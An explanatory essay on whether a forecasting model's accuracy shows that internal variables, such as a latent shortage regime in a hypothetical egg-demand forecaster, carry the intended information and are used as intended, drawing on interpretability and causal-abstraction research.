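# Whether predictive accuracy shows that a model's internal variables are used as intended

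## What it means for an internal variable to be used as intended

An internal variable is any quantity that a model computes between its input and its output. A small statistical forecasting model may have a handful of them, and a neural network may have millions. Designers often add one for a particular purpose, such as shutting off unhelpful data or tracking whether a market is rising or falling. Developers usually judge the model by how accurate its forecasts are. This raises the question of whether accurate forecasts show that the variable does what its designer intended and, if they don't, how anyone can find out whether it does.

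### Training and scoring a forecaster

A forecasting model uses past observations to make a prediction. A grocery store might use one to predict next week's demand for a product from its daily sales and price, and the date. The model's predictions depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly compares the model's forecasts for past weeks with the known demand and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, until the forecasts fit the past data.

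A close fit to the past proves little, because a model with enough weights can reproduce almost any record. Developers therefore keep some data out of training and score the model on those. With sales records, these held-out data are normally the most recent weeks. Forecast error is the distance between prediction and outcome on held-out data, and there are several ways to compute it. *Error measures*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, defines a single error as the forecast minus the demand, and two common averages over n forecasts as follows:

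- Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) × the sum of |error|
- Mean squared error (MSE) = (1/n) × the sum of error²

The choice between MAE and MSE can change which forecast scores better. In the chapter's example, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast stays flat at 11, so each error is 1 unit and both the MAE and the MSE are 1. Another forecast follows the zigzag but is always half a unit low, which gives an MAE of 0.5 and an MSE of 0.25. If one month's demand changes from 10 to 20, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but the flat forecast now has the lower MSE (9 against 11.25), because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

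Some forecasting models output probabilities instead of single numbers. A common score for them is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a model gives an 80 percent chance that a product will sell out and it does, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it does not, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

### Activations, hidden states, gates and latent variables

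Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The resulting numbers are called activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations depend on the input.

Networks that read a sequence step by step also carry information from one step to the next. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, calls this the hidden state and writes it as h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1)), so the new state depends on the current input and the previous state. In practice the hidden state is a compressed summary of what the network has read so far, though in principle it could store everything. Training determines what the summary contains.

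A gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one signal gets through, or how two signals mix. In the network that *Gated Recurrent Units (GRU)* describes, the new hidden state is z × (old state) + (1 − z) × (candidate state), where z is the gate. With an old state of 100 and a candidate of 40, a gate of 0.9 gives 94 and a gate of 0.1 gives 46. According to the chapter, designers want gates to hold on to an important early observation, skip irrelevant ones, and reset the state at a break such as the turn from a falling to a rising stock market. These are hopes about what the gates will do after training, since the formula itself only mixes two numbers.

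A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model infers to explain or predict the data. Many forecasters include a latent regime. The economist James Hamilton used "regime" for episodes that differ markedly in how a series behaves, and *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) applies his definition to product demand. The demand model in *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026) has three regimes, in which hourly demand runs at about 58, 78 or 118 percent of its usual level for that hour. The regimes overlap, so a single hour's orders are weak evidence about which one is in force. A model does better by gathering evidence over time, which it can do in a hidden state, as *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand* (2026) explains for the long short-term memory network, another gated design.

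### A regime variable for shortages

Suppose a grocery store normally sells 100 cartons of eggs a week, but last week it sold 40. Perhaps customers wanted fewer eggs, in which case 40 is a sensible forecast for next week. Or perhaps the delivery fell short and the shelf was empty by Wednesday, though customers would have bought 100. A forecaster that treats the two cases alike will make bad mistakes. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2017) describes the usual mistake, in which the model treats zero sales of an out-of-stock item as zero demand and forecasts too low.

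Where a store records its stockouts, the repair is simple. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales with stockouts marked, comes with a formula that takes recorded sales as the demand when stock was available and substitutes an estimate when it was not. The store in this example has no such record. Its designer therefore adds a latent variable, r, which should be near 0 after a normal week and near 1 after a shortage. The model has to infer r from clues such as the pattern of daily sales, since a shortage shows up as ordinary sales followed by several days of nothing. The designer wants the rest of the model to behave roughly like this:

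forecast = (1 − r) × last week's sales + r × usual demand

After a week of 40 sales, the forecast should be 40 if r is 0 and 100 if r is 1.

An internal variable's intended role has three parts: what information it should carry, which later computation should use it, and how the output should respond to it. If the designer writes the formula that uses a variable r into the model by hand, only the value of r is in doubt. In most neural forecasters, though, the later layers learn what to do with r, and they may learn a different use from the one the designer intended.

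### Content, use and response

The variable r plays its intended role when it meets three separate conditions. The first, content, is that r encodes the regime, so that someone who saw only r could tell shortages from normal weeks. The second, use, is that the forecast relies on r. The third, response, is that the forecast changes in the right direction when r changes.

Philosophers of cognitive science draw similar distinctions when they ask what makes an internal state a representation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three criteria: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four aspects, including whether the information is relevant to the system's goals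 and whether later stages can read its format. Harding's criterion of use presupposes that the state carries information about the property. Here, a variable is used if the forecast depends on it, whatever information it carries, so whether it carries the intended information is a separate question.

A few hypothetical forecasters show how the answers can differ. Suppose every shortage in the store's records happened in December and left exactly 40 cartons to sell. Demand itself also sometimes fell to 40, but only in other months. In all remaining weeks, the store sold 100.

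In one forecaster, r tracks shortages perfectly, but the later layers don't use it. They rely on another internal variable, q, which picks up the same pattern in the daily sales. So r has the intended content but isn't used as intended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, in its discussion of methods for reading information out of activations, that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

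In another case, the forecast depends on r exactly as the designer's formula specifies, but r is 1 throughout December and 0 for the rest of the year. The use and response conditions hold, but the content condition fails because r encodes the date. This failure is easy to miss because r is 1 in every shortage week in these records, so comparing the two would show a strong correlation. Baker and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in the brain, where a cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could equally represent an edge in the image, a boundary between objects or a piece of texture.

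A third forecaster has learned the rule: forecast = last week's sales + 80q − 20r. Both q and r are 1 after a shortage and 0 otherwise. After a shortage the forecast is 40 + 80 − 20 = 100, which is right. The content condition holds because r tracks shortages, and the use condition holds because changing r changes the forecast. The response condition fails because raising r on its own lowers the forecast by 20, when it should raise it. This error can't be seen in the records because q always changes together with r and has a larger effect.

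The table compares these with a forecaster that works as the designer intended. The last column shows the result when someone changes r by hand from 0 to 1 after a real drop in demand.

| Forecaster | What r carries | Forecast after a December shortage | Forecast after a June shortage | Effect of changing r by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | Shortages | 100 | 100 | 40 → 100 |
| Later layers ignore r | Shortages | 100 | 100 | 40 → 40 |
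| r follows the calendar | December | 100 | 40 | 40 → 100 |
| r pushes the wrong way | Shortages | 100 | 100 | 40 → 20 |

A forecast that does not depend on r cannot respond to it correctly, so correct response requires use. This is the only such dependence between the questions. A model can also use r without using any information r carries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a street map of Toronto. A person who can only soak up spilled milk with the map does use it, but gets nothing from what it shows about the streets. Similarly, suppose r were 0.5 every week and the later layers added 20 × r to every forecast. Deleting r would lower every forecast by 10 cartons, so the forecast would depend on r, but the deletion would remove no information about shortages.

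The last column of the table involves giving the model a false value on purpose. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the reasoning with a small circuit that compares two pairs of items. One internal variable is 1 if the first pair match, another is 1 if the second pair match, and the output is 1 if those two variables are equal. Suppose both pairs match, so the output is 1. Forcing the second variable to 0 changes the output to 0, which is wrong for these items but is the answer the circuit should give if the second pair differed. This is good evidence that the variable stands for "the second pair match" in the rest of the computation. Similarly, if r is set to 1 after a real drop in demand, a forecast of 100 is wrong for that week, but it is the result the designer should hope to see.

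### Who needs to know

Sometimes people read the variable directly. *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities*, by Chauvet and Piger, publishes the regime variable of a model fitted to four monthly series on employment, industrial production, income and sales. The model put the probability of recession in June 2026 at 0.60 percent. People consult such a series to learn the regime, so the variable's content matters most. If the egg forecaster's r appeared on a manager's screen under the label "shortage," the calendar version would raise a false alarm in every well-stocked week of December.

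The forecaster that ignores r and the one that adjusts for it in the wrong direction both forecast correctly as long as nobody changes r, but planners may need to change it. A manager who wonders whether a short delivery caused last week's poor sales may set r to 0 and then to 1 and compare the orders the model recommends. With the first forecaster, the two orders are the same, so the manager may conclude that shortages make no difference. With the second, the manager would order fewer eggs for a shortage, even though customers want more than the sales suggest.

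How a model works internally can also matter to people who never inspect or alter it, because conditions change. Data are in-distribution if they are drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Held-out weeks from the same years, with the same pattern of deliveries, are in-distribution, so any coincidence in the training data is likely to hold in them too. A shortage in June, after a fire at a packing plant, is out-of-distribution for a store that has only had shortages in December. The calendar forecaster then predicts 40 cartons when customers want 100. The forecaster that ignores r still predicts June demand correctly, because q still responds to the empty shelf. So a variable that fails its intended role does not always make the forecasts unreliable when conditions change, and how much the failure matters depends on what people want from the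 model.

Some people have little reason to ask whether a model's internal variables are used as intended. A store that needs only next week's sales forecast, and whose customers and suppliers behave as before, can compare forecasts with sales without examining how the model works. Even then, forecast error is only a proxy for how well the forecasts serve the store. *Error measures* points out that forecasts exist to support decisions, and that two forecasts of different accuracy are equally good if they lead to the same production plan. But the plan also depends only on the forecast. Some people go further and hold that only accuracy should count in any model, a view that needs a separate argument.

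Checking whether an internal variable is used as intended starts with what low error alone can show. The next steps are to state the variable's intended role precisely enough that a test could fail, record the variable during training and forecasting, and look for signs that the forecaster ignores it. After that, tests of content try to read the regime from the variable, tests of use remove or swap it, and tests of response check which way the forecast moves.

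## What low forecast error can and cannot establish about the inside of a model

Forecast error can be almost unaffected by an internal variable, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model mixes two forecasts of next week's egg demand, and a gate g sets the mix: (1 − g) × the first forecast + g × the second. Both forecasts are right on average. Their errors each have a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.95 because both forecasts rely on nearly the same sales records. The mean squared error of the mix is then:

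MSE = (1 − g)² + g² + 2g(1 − g)(0.95) = 1 − 0.1 × g(1 − g)

The MSE is 1 when g is 0 or 1 and falls only to 0.975 at the best setting, g = 0.5. If weekly errors are independent and normally distributed, a developer would need about 630 held-out weeks, or twelve years of sales, for the difference in MSE between gates of 0 and 0.5 to reach two standard errors. Gates of 0.1 and 0.9 both give an MSE of 0.991, so no amount of data could distinguish them by MSE. The loss constrains the gate only to the extent that the two forecasts differ. If the forecasts' errors were uncorrelated, the best gate would halve the MSE.

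The regime variable r in the egg forecaster can also take any value in most weeks without changing the forecast. The designer's formula mixes last week's sales with usual demand, and after a normal week both are 100, so the forecast is 100 whatever r is. The calendar version of r could therefore be 1 in every well-stocked week of December without adding to the error. After a shortage, last week's sales are 40 and usual demand is 100, so the forecast is 100 only if r is 1. If the designer wrote the formula by hand, low error in the weeks after shortages is good evidence about r. Low average error over the whole year is much weaker evidence. If one week in 50 follows a shortage and r is stuck at 0, the forecast misses by 60 cartons in that week, which adds only 1.2 cartons to the mean absolute error.

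### Different internal variables, same forecasts

Statisticians call a quantity in a model identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the data. Many internal variables are not identifiable. Suppose the later layers of the egg forecaster learn their own formula. The network can then store 0 for a shortage and 1 for a normal week, as long as the later layers swap the two terms of the mix. It could equally store 7 and 3. The forecasts are the same for every input, so no measure of forecast error can distinguish these versions. But the version that stores 1 for a normal week would mislead a manager who took 1 to mean a shortage.

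McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, proves a general version of this. When each latent variable has its own measurements, one can recode each variable in any reversible way and change the rule linking it to its measurements to compensate, and the distribution of the measurements stays the same, even if they are noisy. McCormick also shows that a larger sample does not help. If two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data but imply different answers to a question, any method that uses only the data must be wrong at least half the time under one of them, because it gives any particular answer equally often under both mechanisms and can't give two different answers more than half the time each.

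Data of a different kind can help. Gregor Mendel crossed hybrid pea plants, all with round yellow seeds, and found four types of offspring in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. His theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that gives every offspring, whatever its parents, a 3/4 chance of being round and an independent 3/4 chance of being yellow. Their predictions differ when a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant, where Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types. McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on simulated data from only the first kind of cross, then tested them on the second. On average, the networks with near-best test loss on the first cross gave round yellow offspring a probability of almost half instead of the correct quarter. Adding labelled data from several kinds of cross, including the second, brought the predictions close to a quarter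 each. That improvement is unsurprising, since the new training data contained the answer. The more useful result is that low test loss on the first cross did not reveal the mistake.

Non-identifiability also affects how forecasts change when an input changes. In another simulation, McCormick generated data with 20 inputs. The outcome was the sine of the first input plus 0.1 times the second, plus a little noise. The second input was nearly a copy of the first, twelve others had a curved relationship to the first, and six were pure noise. McCormick trained 22 flexible models on the same data: ten neural networks, eight random forests (averages of many decision trees) and four gradient-boosting models (trees added one after another to correct the remaining errors). All had a test MSE between about 0.003 and 0.005, close to the minimum of 0.0025 set by the noise.

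The derivatives, which are the amounts by which the forecast changes per unit change in each input, differed between models. The variance of these slopes between models ranged from about 0.00002 to about 120. The largest values are partly an artefact, because a decision tree's forecast moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and enormous at a jump. Most of the variances were near 0.001, and the slopes varied less among the neural networks than among the tree models. Still, a variance of 0.001 means a standard deviation of about 0.03, almost a third of the second input's true slope of 0.1. The differences between models were clearer when McCormick moved the second input from −3 to 3 and held the others fixed. The forecasts diverged markedly, because the training data contained almost no cases in which the first two inputs differed by much. Likewise, the wrong-way response in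 the egg forecaster was invisible in the records because q and r always changed together.

### When the most accurate fit gives a latent variable the wrong value

The data don't determine the value of a latent variable that is non-identifiable. If the model has the wrong form, training for accuracy can also push the value away from the truth. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution, and mis-specified otherwise. In a well-specified model, maximising predictive accuracy recovers the true parameters as the data grow, given some technical conditions. These must include identifiability, because otherwise different settings could predict equally well.

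Steinhardt's first example is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose the true relationship is y = x². If the data cover x from 0 to 1 evenly, the best line has a slope of 1, and its typical error is only about 0.07. If they cover x from 2 to 3, the best line has a slope of 5. The curve has no single slope, and the first line predicts 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Collecting more data does not solve this problem, which makes it different from overfitting, where a model with too little data fits the noise.

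The error is harder to see in a latent variable because the variable has a name. Steinhardt describes a model that uses purchases to infer how much consumers value different drinks. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no data on temperature. The most accurate fit may then attribute the preference to another input that correlates with the weather, or move the values of all the drinks closer together so that chance can explain more of the choices. The inferred values would be biased even though the model predicted purchases well.

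The egg forecaster can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose many customers leave town during school holidays, so the store sells 40 cartons from full shelves, and demand returns to 100 the following week. The designer's formula has no term for holidays. After a holiday week, it predicts 40 if r is 0 and 100 if r is 1. Training therefore moves r towards 1, although there was no shortage. The correct value, 0, would make the forecast worse, so reducing error conflicts with making r stand for shortages.

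A more flexible model can avoid this conflict. A neural network could fit the curve in Steinhardt's first example, or learn a separate adjustment for holidays. But such a network usually has many ways to arrange its internal variables, which brings back the problem of non-identifiability. Steinhardt suggests judging a latent variable by whether it supports good predictions in many different situations, including ones that result from deliberate changes, rather than only in data like the training data.

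### Nearly equal predictions

Two models that make exactly the same predictions might have closely related internal variables. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is true. The models it considers turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and hold a list of the same length for every possible output. The probability of an output depends on how well its list aligns with the input's representation. Many image classifiers and language models have this form at their final layer.

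A known theorem shows that if two of these models assign the same probabilities to every output on every input, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. The theorem requires the representations to vary in every available dimension. Individual variables can still differ between the models, because a rotation can spread a quantity that one model stores in a single coordinate over all the coordinates of the other.

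Real models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that near agreement guarantees much less about their internals than exact agreement does. They measure agreement by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. A forecaster's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by exactly the KL divergence from the true distribution to the forecaster's. The proof constructs two models that have a KL divergence near zero but very different internals.

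In the first model, the outputs are arrows around a circle, and each input's representation points close to the arrow of its most likely output. The second model has the same arrows in a different order, with each input moved along with its own arrow. The most likely output is the same in both models, but the neighbouring outputs, which come next in probability, are different. Lengthening all the arrows raises the probability of the most likely output in both models and shrinks the rest towards zero. In a numerical version, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. A similarity score that equals 1 for linearly related representations stayed at 0.001 or below throughout.

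Two models can therefore come arbitrarily close to the best possible log loss and still have dissimilar representations, at least on data where each input has a single correct label. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, using only two numbers to represent each image. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity score between the representations was only 0.55. This supports the claim that similar accuracy does not imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about models with near-equal predictions, because the two networks often gave quite different probabilities, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 between them.

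Models that are close enough under some distances stricter than KL divergence do have similar representations. KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so disagreements about very unlikely outputs hardly count. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that also counts unlikely outputs, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary over inputs and outputs. If two models are within ε on this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in a representation. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), and the CIFAR-10 networks were further apart than that. On simpler synthetic data, wider networks were closer together and had more similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a similar bound for a distance between logits, the scores that a model converts into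 probabilities. Ordinary error metrics measure neither distance, and both results concern only the representations at the final layer.

### Different beliefs about a hidden regime

A latent regime raises the same problem over time. A forecaster that tracks a regime has to weaken its belief before adding new evidence, because the regime may have switched since the last observation. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for this weakening step. One is the exact calculation from probability theory. The other shrinks the belief in every regime by a common factor and caps confidence.

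They measure beliefs in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two regimes. As switches become rarer, the largest gap between the two rules' log-odds grows without limit. But at a belief where the gap grows this way, the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities falls to zero. A second theorem covers sequences of observations whose length grows with the logarithm of one over the switching probability. If both rules process the same sequence, the expected KL divergence between their final beliefs also tends to zero as switches become rarer.

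When log-odds are extreme, a large difference in them barely changes a model's output, because the function that converts them to probabilities is almost flat there. For example, log-odds of 20 in favor of one regime leave a chance of about 1 in 485 million that the other is in force, while log-odds of 10 leave a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The log-odds differ by a factor of two, but the probability of the favored regime rounds to 100 percent in both cases. The KL divergence from the first belief to the second is about 0.00005 nats, and in the other direction it is about 0.0004 nats.

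The difference can matter if the regime later switches. Suppose each new week's data then move the log-odds by 2 towards the new regime. If nothing else changes the beliefs, the one that started at 10 reaches even odds after five weeks and the one that started at 20 after ten. Wen and colleagues saw a related effect in simulations with two regimes and a switching probability of 1 in 256. They included a simpler rule that weakens beliefs a little at each step but doesn't cap confidence. Over 2,048 observations, which contain about eight switches on average, its KL divergence from the exact beliefs reached 5.53 nats, while the capped rules stayed accurate. A test of only seven observations could have missed this error, because a switch is unlikely in that time and the rule could come close to the exact calculation.

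The theorems apply to a fixed number of regimes as switches become ever rarer, and they assume normally distributed observations. The guaranteed gap also grows slowly. At the belief used in the proof, it approaches about 0.04 times the logarithm of one over the switching probability, so a gap of 10 would require extremely rare switches, although other beliefs can produce larger gaps. Wen and colleagues specified the capped rule themselves rather than training a network to learn it. Their experiments with trained networks did not meet the success criterion they had set in advance, and they do not claim that learned models behave this way. Their results show that a large internal error need not reduce forecast accuracy, but do not establish when it must.

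### What an accurate forecaster must contain

Accuracy is still evidence about the inside of a model. If a forecaster reads a sequence step by step and predicts it as well as possible, its state must contain any information from the past that the future depends on. For example, take a sequence of bits in groups of three, where the first two bits of each group are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Remembering the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a forecaster that forgets the first bit can't predict the third.

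In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained networks hold such information. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences from small processes with hidden states. For every sequence, probability theory gives the ideal belief about the current hidden state, and they used linear regression to look for these beliefs in the activations. For a process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal pattern, and the regression recovered a close match to it from the network's last layer. The match improved during training, held up on data left out of the regression, and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences.

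In the three-bit process, many of the 36 different beliefs imply the same next-bit prediction, yet the network still distinguished them. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between the beliefs recovered from the activations, while distances between next-bit predictions explained 31 percent. No single layer held the full pattern, and Shai and colleagues recovered it only by combining the activations of all layers. A designer who had intended one layer to hold the hidden state would have found only part of it there.

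The argument from optimal prediction applies most directly to recurrent networks, which can use earlier inputs only through their state. A transformer can look back at earlier inputs, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that their experiments support. Those experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Practical forecasters are also not optimal. The theory doesn't require the beliefs to be easy to read, either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly, though linear regression can't recover the beliefs from it. They also did not test whether the networks use the beliefs to make predictions.

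A related theorem concerns systems that choose actions, such as an automated ordering system that plans several deliveries ahead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves. Their proof is a method for extracting that knowledge. To find the probability p that an action has a certain result, an investigator offers the agent a choice between two goals, either that the result occurs at most k times in n tries or that it occurs more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a competent agent tends to choose the more likely one. As k rises, the agent switches from the second goal to the first near k = np, so dividing k at the switch by n gives an estimate of p.

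The estimate of p has an error of at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With p = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the environment's rules never change. The goals must also take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for immediate goals need not encode these probabilities at all.

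*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extension matters for hidden regimes, but it requires goals that refer to the true hidden states, so an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the guarantee can fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the hidden states.

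### From information somewhere inside to one named variable

These theorems do not show where a model keeps its information. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes a world model in the agent's behaviour but does not show that the agent uses it for planning or any other specific purpose. For the egg store, accurate forecasts after both shortages and real drops in demand would show that some part of the forecaster distinguishes the two. That part could be q, and r might then duplicate q, carry patterns unrelated to shortages, or carry nothing, a failure known as posterior collapse.

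A designer can make accuracy more informative by removing the other routes. Suppose the later layers receive only last week's sales and r. If sales were 40 in two different weeks, once after a short delivery and once after a real drop in demand, the inputs to those layers can differ only in r. If the forecast is 100 in the first case and 40 in the second, r must differ between the two weeks and the forecast must depend on it. But r could still be high in normal weeks and low in shortages, or follow the calendar as in the December example.

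## Stating the intended role so that a test can fail

Suppose the designer of the egg forecaster trains it, plots r and finds that r rises every December. The designer could then decide that r was always meant to capture "unusual trading conditions", and r would seem to work. Almost any behaviour fits some description chosen afterwards, so a check starts with a specification written before training. It names the variable and states what it should carry, which part of the model should read it, how the output should respond, and what results would count as failure.

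Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, which requires "clear criteria for success or failure". It is reproducible if repeated runs yield the same mechanism and the finding holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it specifies in advance what the model will do in untried conditions.

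Their example is a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. In an invented set of training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could then stand for "doctor" or for "man", and only the "doctor" reading implies a bias. Telling the two readings apart requires testing the model on other sentences, such as ones about female doctors. The calendar version of r poses the same problem, because every shortage in the training data fell in December. Lee and colleagues also rate four common families of interpretation methods, and none clearly meets all three standards, though the ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

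### A specification for the regime variable

In the egg forecaster, r is the number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from a week's daily sales. Only the layers that produce next week's forecast should take it as input. The store has no record of stockouts, so the designer also needs a way to find out when they happened. Staff at 20 branches could note every evening for a year whether the egg shelf is empty, which would cover 1,040 weeks of sales. If fewer than 20 shortages occur outside December, the store could hold back some deliveries to reach that number.

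| Question | What should happen | Comparison | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | r is above 0.5 after a shortage and below 0.5 after any other week | A rule that knows only the month | r misses more than 2 of the 20 shortages outside December, exceeds 0.5 after more than 1 percent of other weeks, or does no better than the rule |
| Use | Overwriting r with its average makes forecasts after shortages worse | The same overwriting of other internal variables, picked at random | Mean absolute error in those weeks rises by less than 10 cartons, or by no more than it typically does for the random variables |
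| Response | Raising r from 0 to 1 moves the forecast from last week's sales to usual demand | The same network before training | The forecast moves less than half that distance in more than 5 percent of weeks with sales at least 20 cartons below usual |

The thresholds are choices, but each should exclude something. The calendar version of r is wrong in every well-stocked week of December, but those weeks make up only about 8 percent of ordinary weeks, so it would pass a 10 percent limit. Because shortages are rare, even the 1 percent limit allows about one false alarm for every two shortages.

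The threshold for use is low because that test checks only whether the forecast depends on r. The earlier forecaster, last week's sales + 80q − 20r, passes it but fails the test of response because r moves the forecast in the wrong direction. If r averages 0.02, overwriting it with that average after a shortage raises the forecast from 100 to about 120, which is enough to pass the test of use.

Twenty shortages is still a small sample, because a variable that catches only 75 percent of shortages in the long run has about a 9 percent chance of missing two or fewer. The designer can also train five copies of the network from different random starting weights and require at least four to pass every test. This would make the claim about r reproducible in the sense Lee and colleagues intend. The designer can make it predictive by writing down that a June shortage should produce a forecast of about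 100 before the store has had one.

### When a variable represents something

The questions in the table resemble Harding's criteria for representation, which are information, use and misrepresentation. Harding turns each criterion into an experiment. Activations carry information about a property if a probe, a small model trained to read the property off them, has an error below a chosen threshold. To test use, an investigator alters the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, and checks whether the output gets worse. The alteration must leave probes for other properties unaffected. Otherwise, erasing information about shortages might also erase information about prices, and a worse forecast would not show that the model had used the information about shortages.

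In Harding's test for misrepresentation, the investigator moves the activations towards the true value of the property. If the output improves, the activations had misrepresented the property. In the holiday weeks described earlier, training pushed r towards 1 even though there was no shortage. Correcting r to 0 makes those forecasts worse, so by this test r is not misrepresenting a shortage. It behaves more like a sign that last week's sales are a poor guide to next week's.

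*What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes patterns of activity that vary with something in the world from signals that carry information for a user. In Harding's experiments, the user is the rest of the network.

Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs among the criteria for representation. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a single task, as Harding does, because this makes explanations less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for its purposes.

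A written specification, though, must make it possible for the variable to be wrong, because a variable that cannot be wrong about shortages cannot fail a test of content. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues point out that when a network departs from an algorithm, a slightly different algorithm with the mistake built in may match it perfectly. Similarly, the calendar version of r is never wrong if its intended content is "December". Its behaviour counts as an error only if the original description takes priority, and the designer gives it priority by writing it down first.

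### Swapping one step of a calculation

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) formalize such a specification in *Causal Abstraction*. It includes a small causal model of the intended calculation, in which each variable has a rule that computes it from others. An alignment connects this model to the network by assigning each variable its own group of activations and a function that translates their values into a value of the variable. Activations outside these groups have no counterpart in the small model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the alignment is necessary because agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions need not show where the network represents each variable.

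An interchange intervention tests the alignment. The investigator runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations in one group. The investigator then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces that group's activations with the recorded ones. If the alignment is correct, the network's output should match the small model's output after the same swap.

The intended calculation for eggs has two steps:

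1. r = 1 if the last two or more days of the week had no sales, and 0 otherwise
2. forecast = (1 − r) × last week's sales + r × usual demand

Suppose a network does this with two activations, a and b, where d is the number of days without sales at the end of the week:

- a = max(0, d − 1)
- b = max(0, d − 2)
- forecast = last week's sales + (a − b) × (usual demand − last week's sales)

The alignment assigns a and b to r, with r = a − b. The base is a week before Easter with 70 cartons sold, no empty days and a usual demand of 120. The activations a and b are both 0, so r is 0 and the forecast is 70. The source is a week with 40 cartons sold, four empty days and a usual demand of 100. Here a is 3 and b is 2, so r is 1 and the forecast is 100.

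Copying 3 and 2 into the base gives 70 + (3 − 2) × (120 − 70) = 120. Setting r to 1 in the base of the two-step calculation also gives 120, so the network passes. A result of 70 would have meant that the forecast does not depend on these activations, and a result of 100 would have meant that the swap had carried over the source's whole forecast. The test can also expose a wrong alignment. If the designer had assigned only a to r, the swap would have given 70 + 3 × 50 = 220, while the two-step calculation still gives 120.

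Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree:

interchange accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps tested

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes interchange accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, because a network can partly match an algorithm. Forecasts are rarely identical, so the designer might count outputs within five cartons of each other as a match. Geiger and colleagues also define a more general score, in which the investigator chooses how to measure the distance between outputs, which swaps to sample and how to summarise the results. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and interchange accuracy is just ordinary accuracy at reproducing the algorithm's outputs. Accurate forecasts therefore show only that the model passes the swaps that leave its internal variables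 unchanged.

The score depends heavily on which pairs of weeks are counted. With one shortage in 50 weeks, two weeks drawn at random differ in r only about 4 percent of the time. In all other pairs the swap should leave the forecast unchanged, so an accurate forecaster that ignores r would score at least 96 percent. The same forecaster would score zero if the designer counted only pairs for which the swap changes the small model's answer by more than the tolerance.

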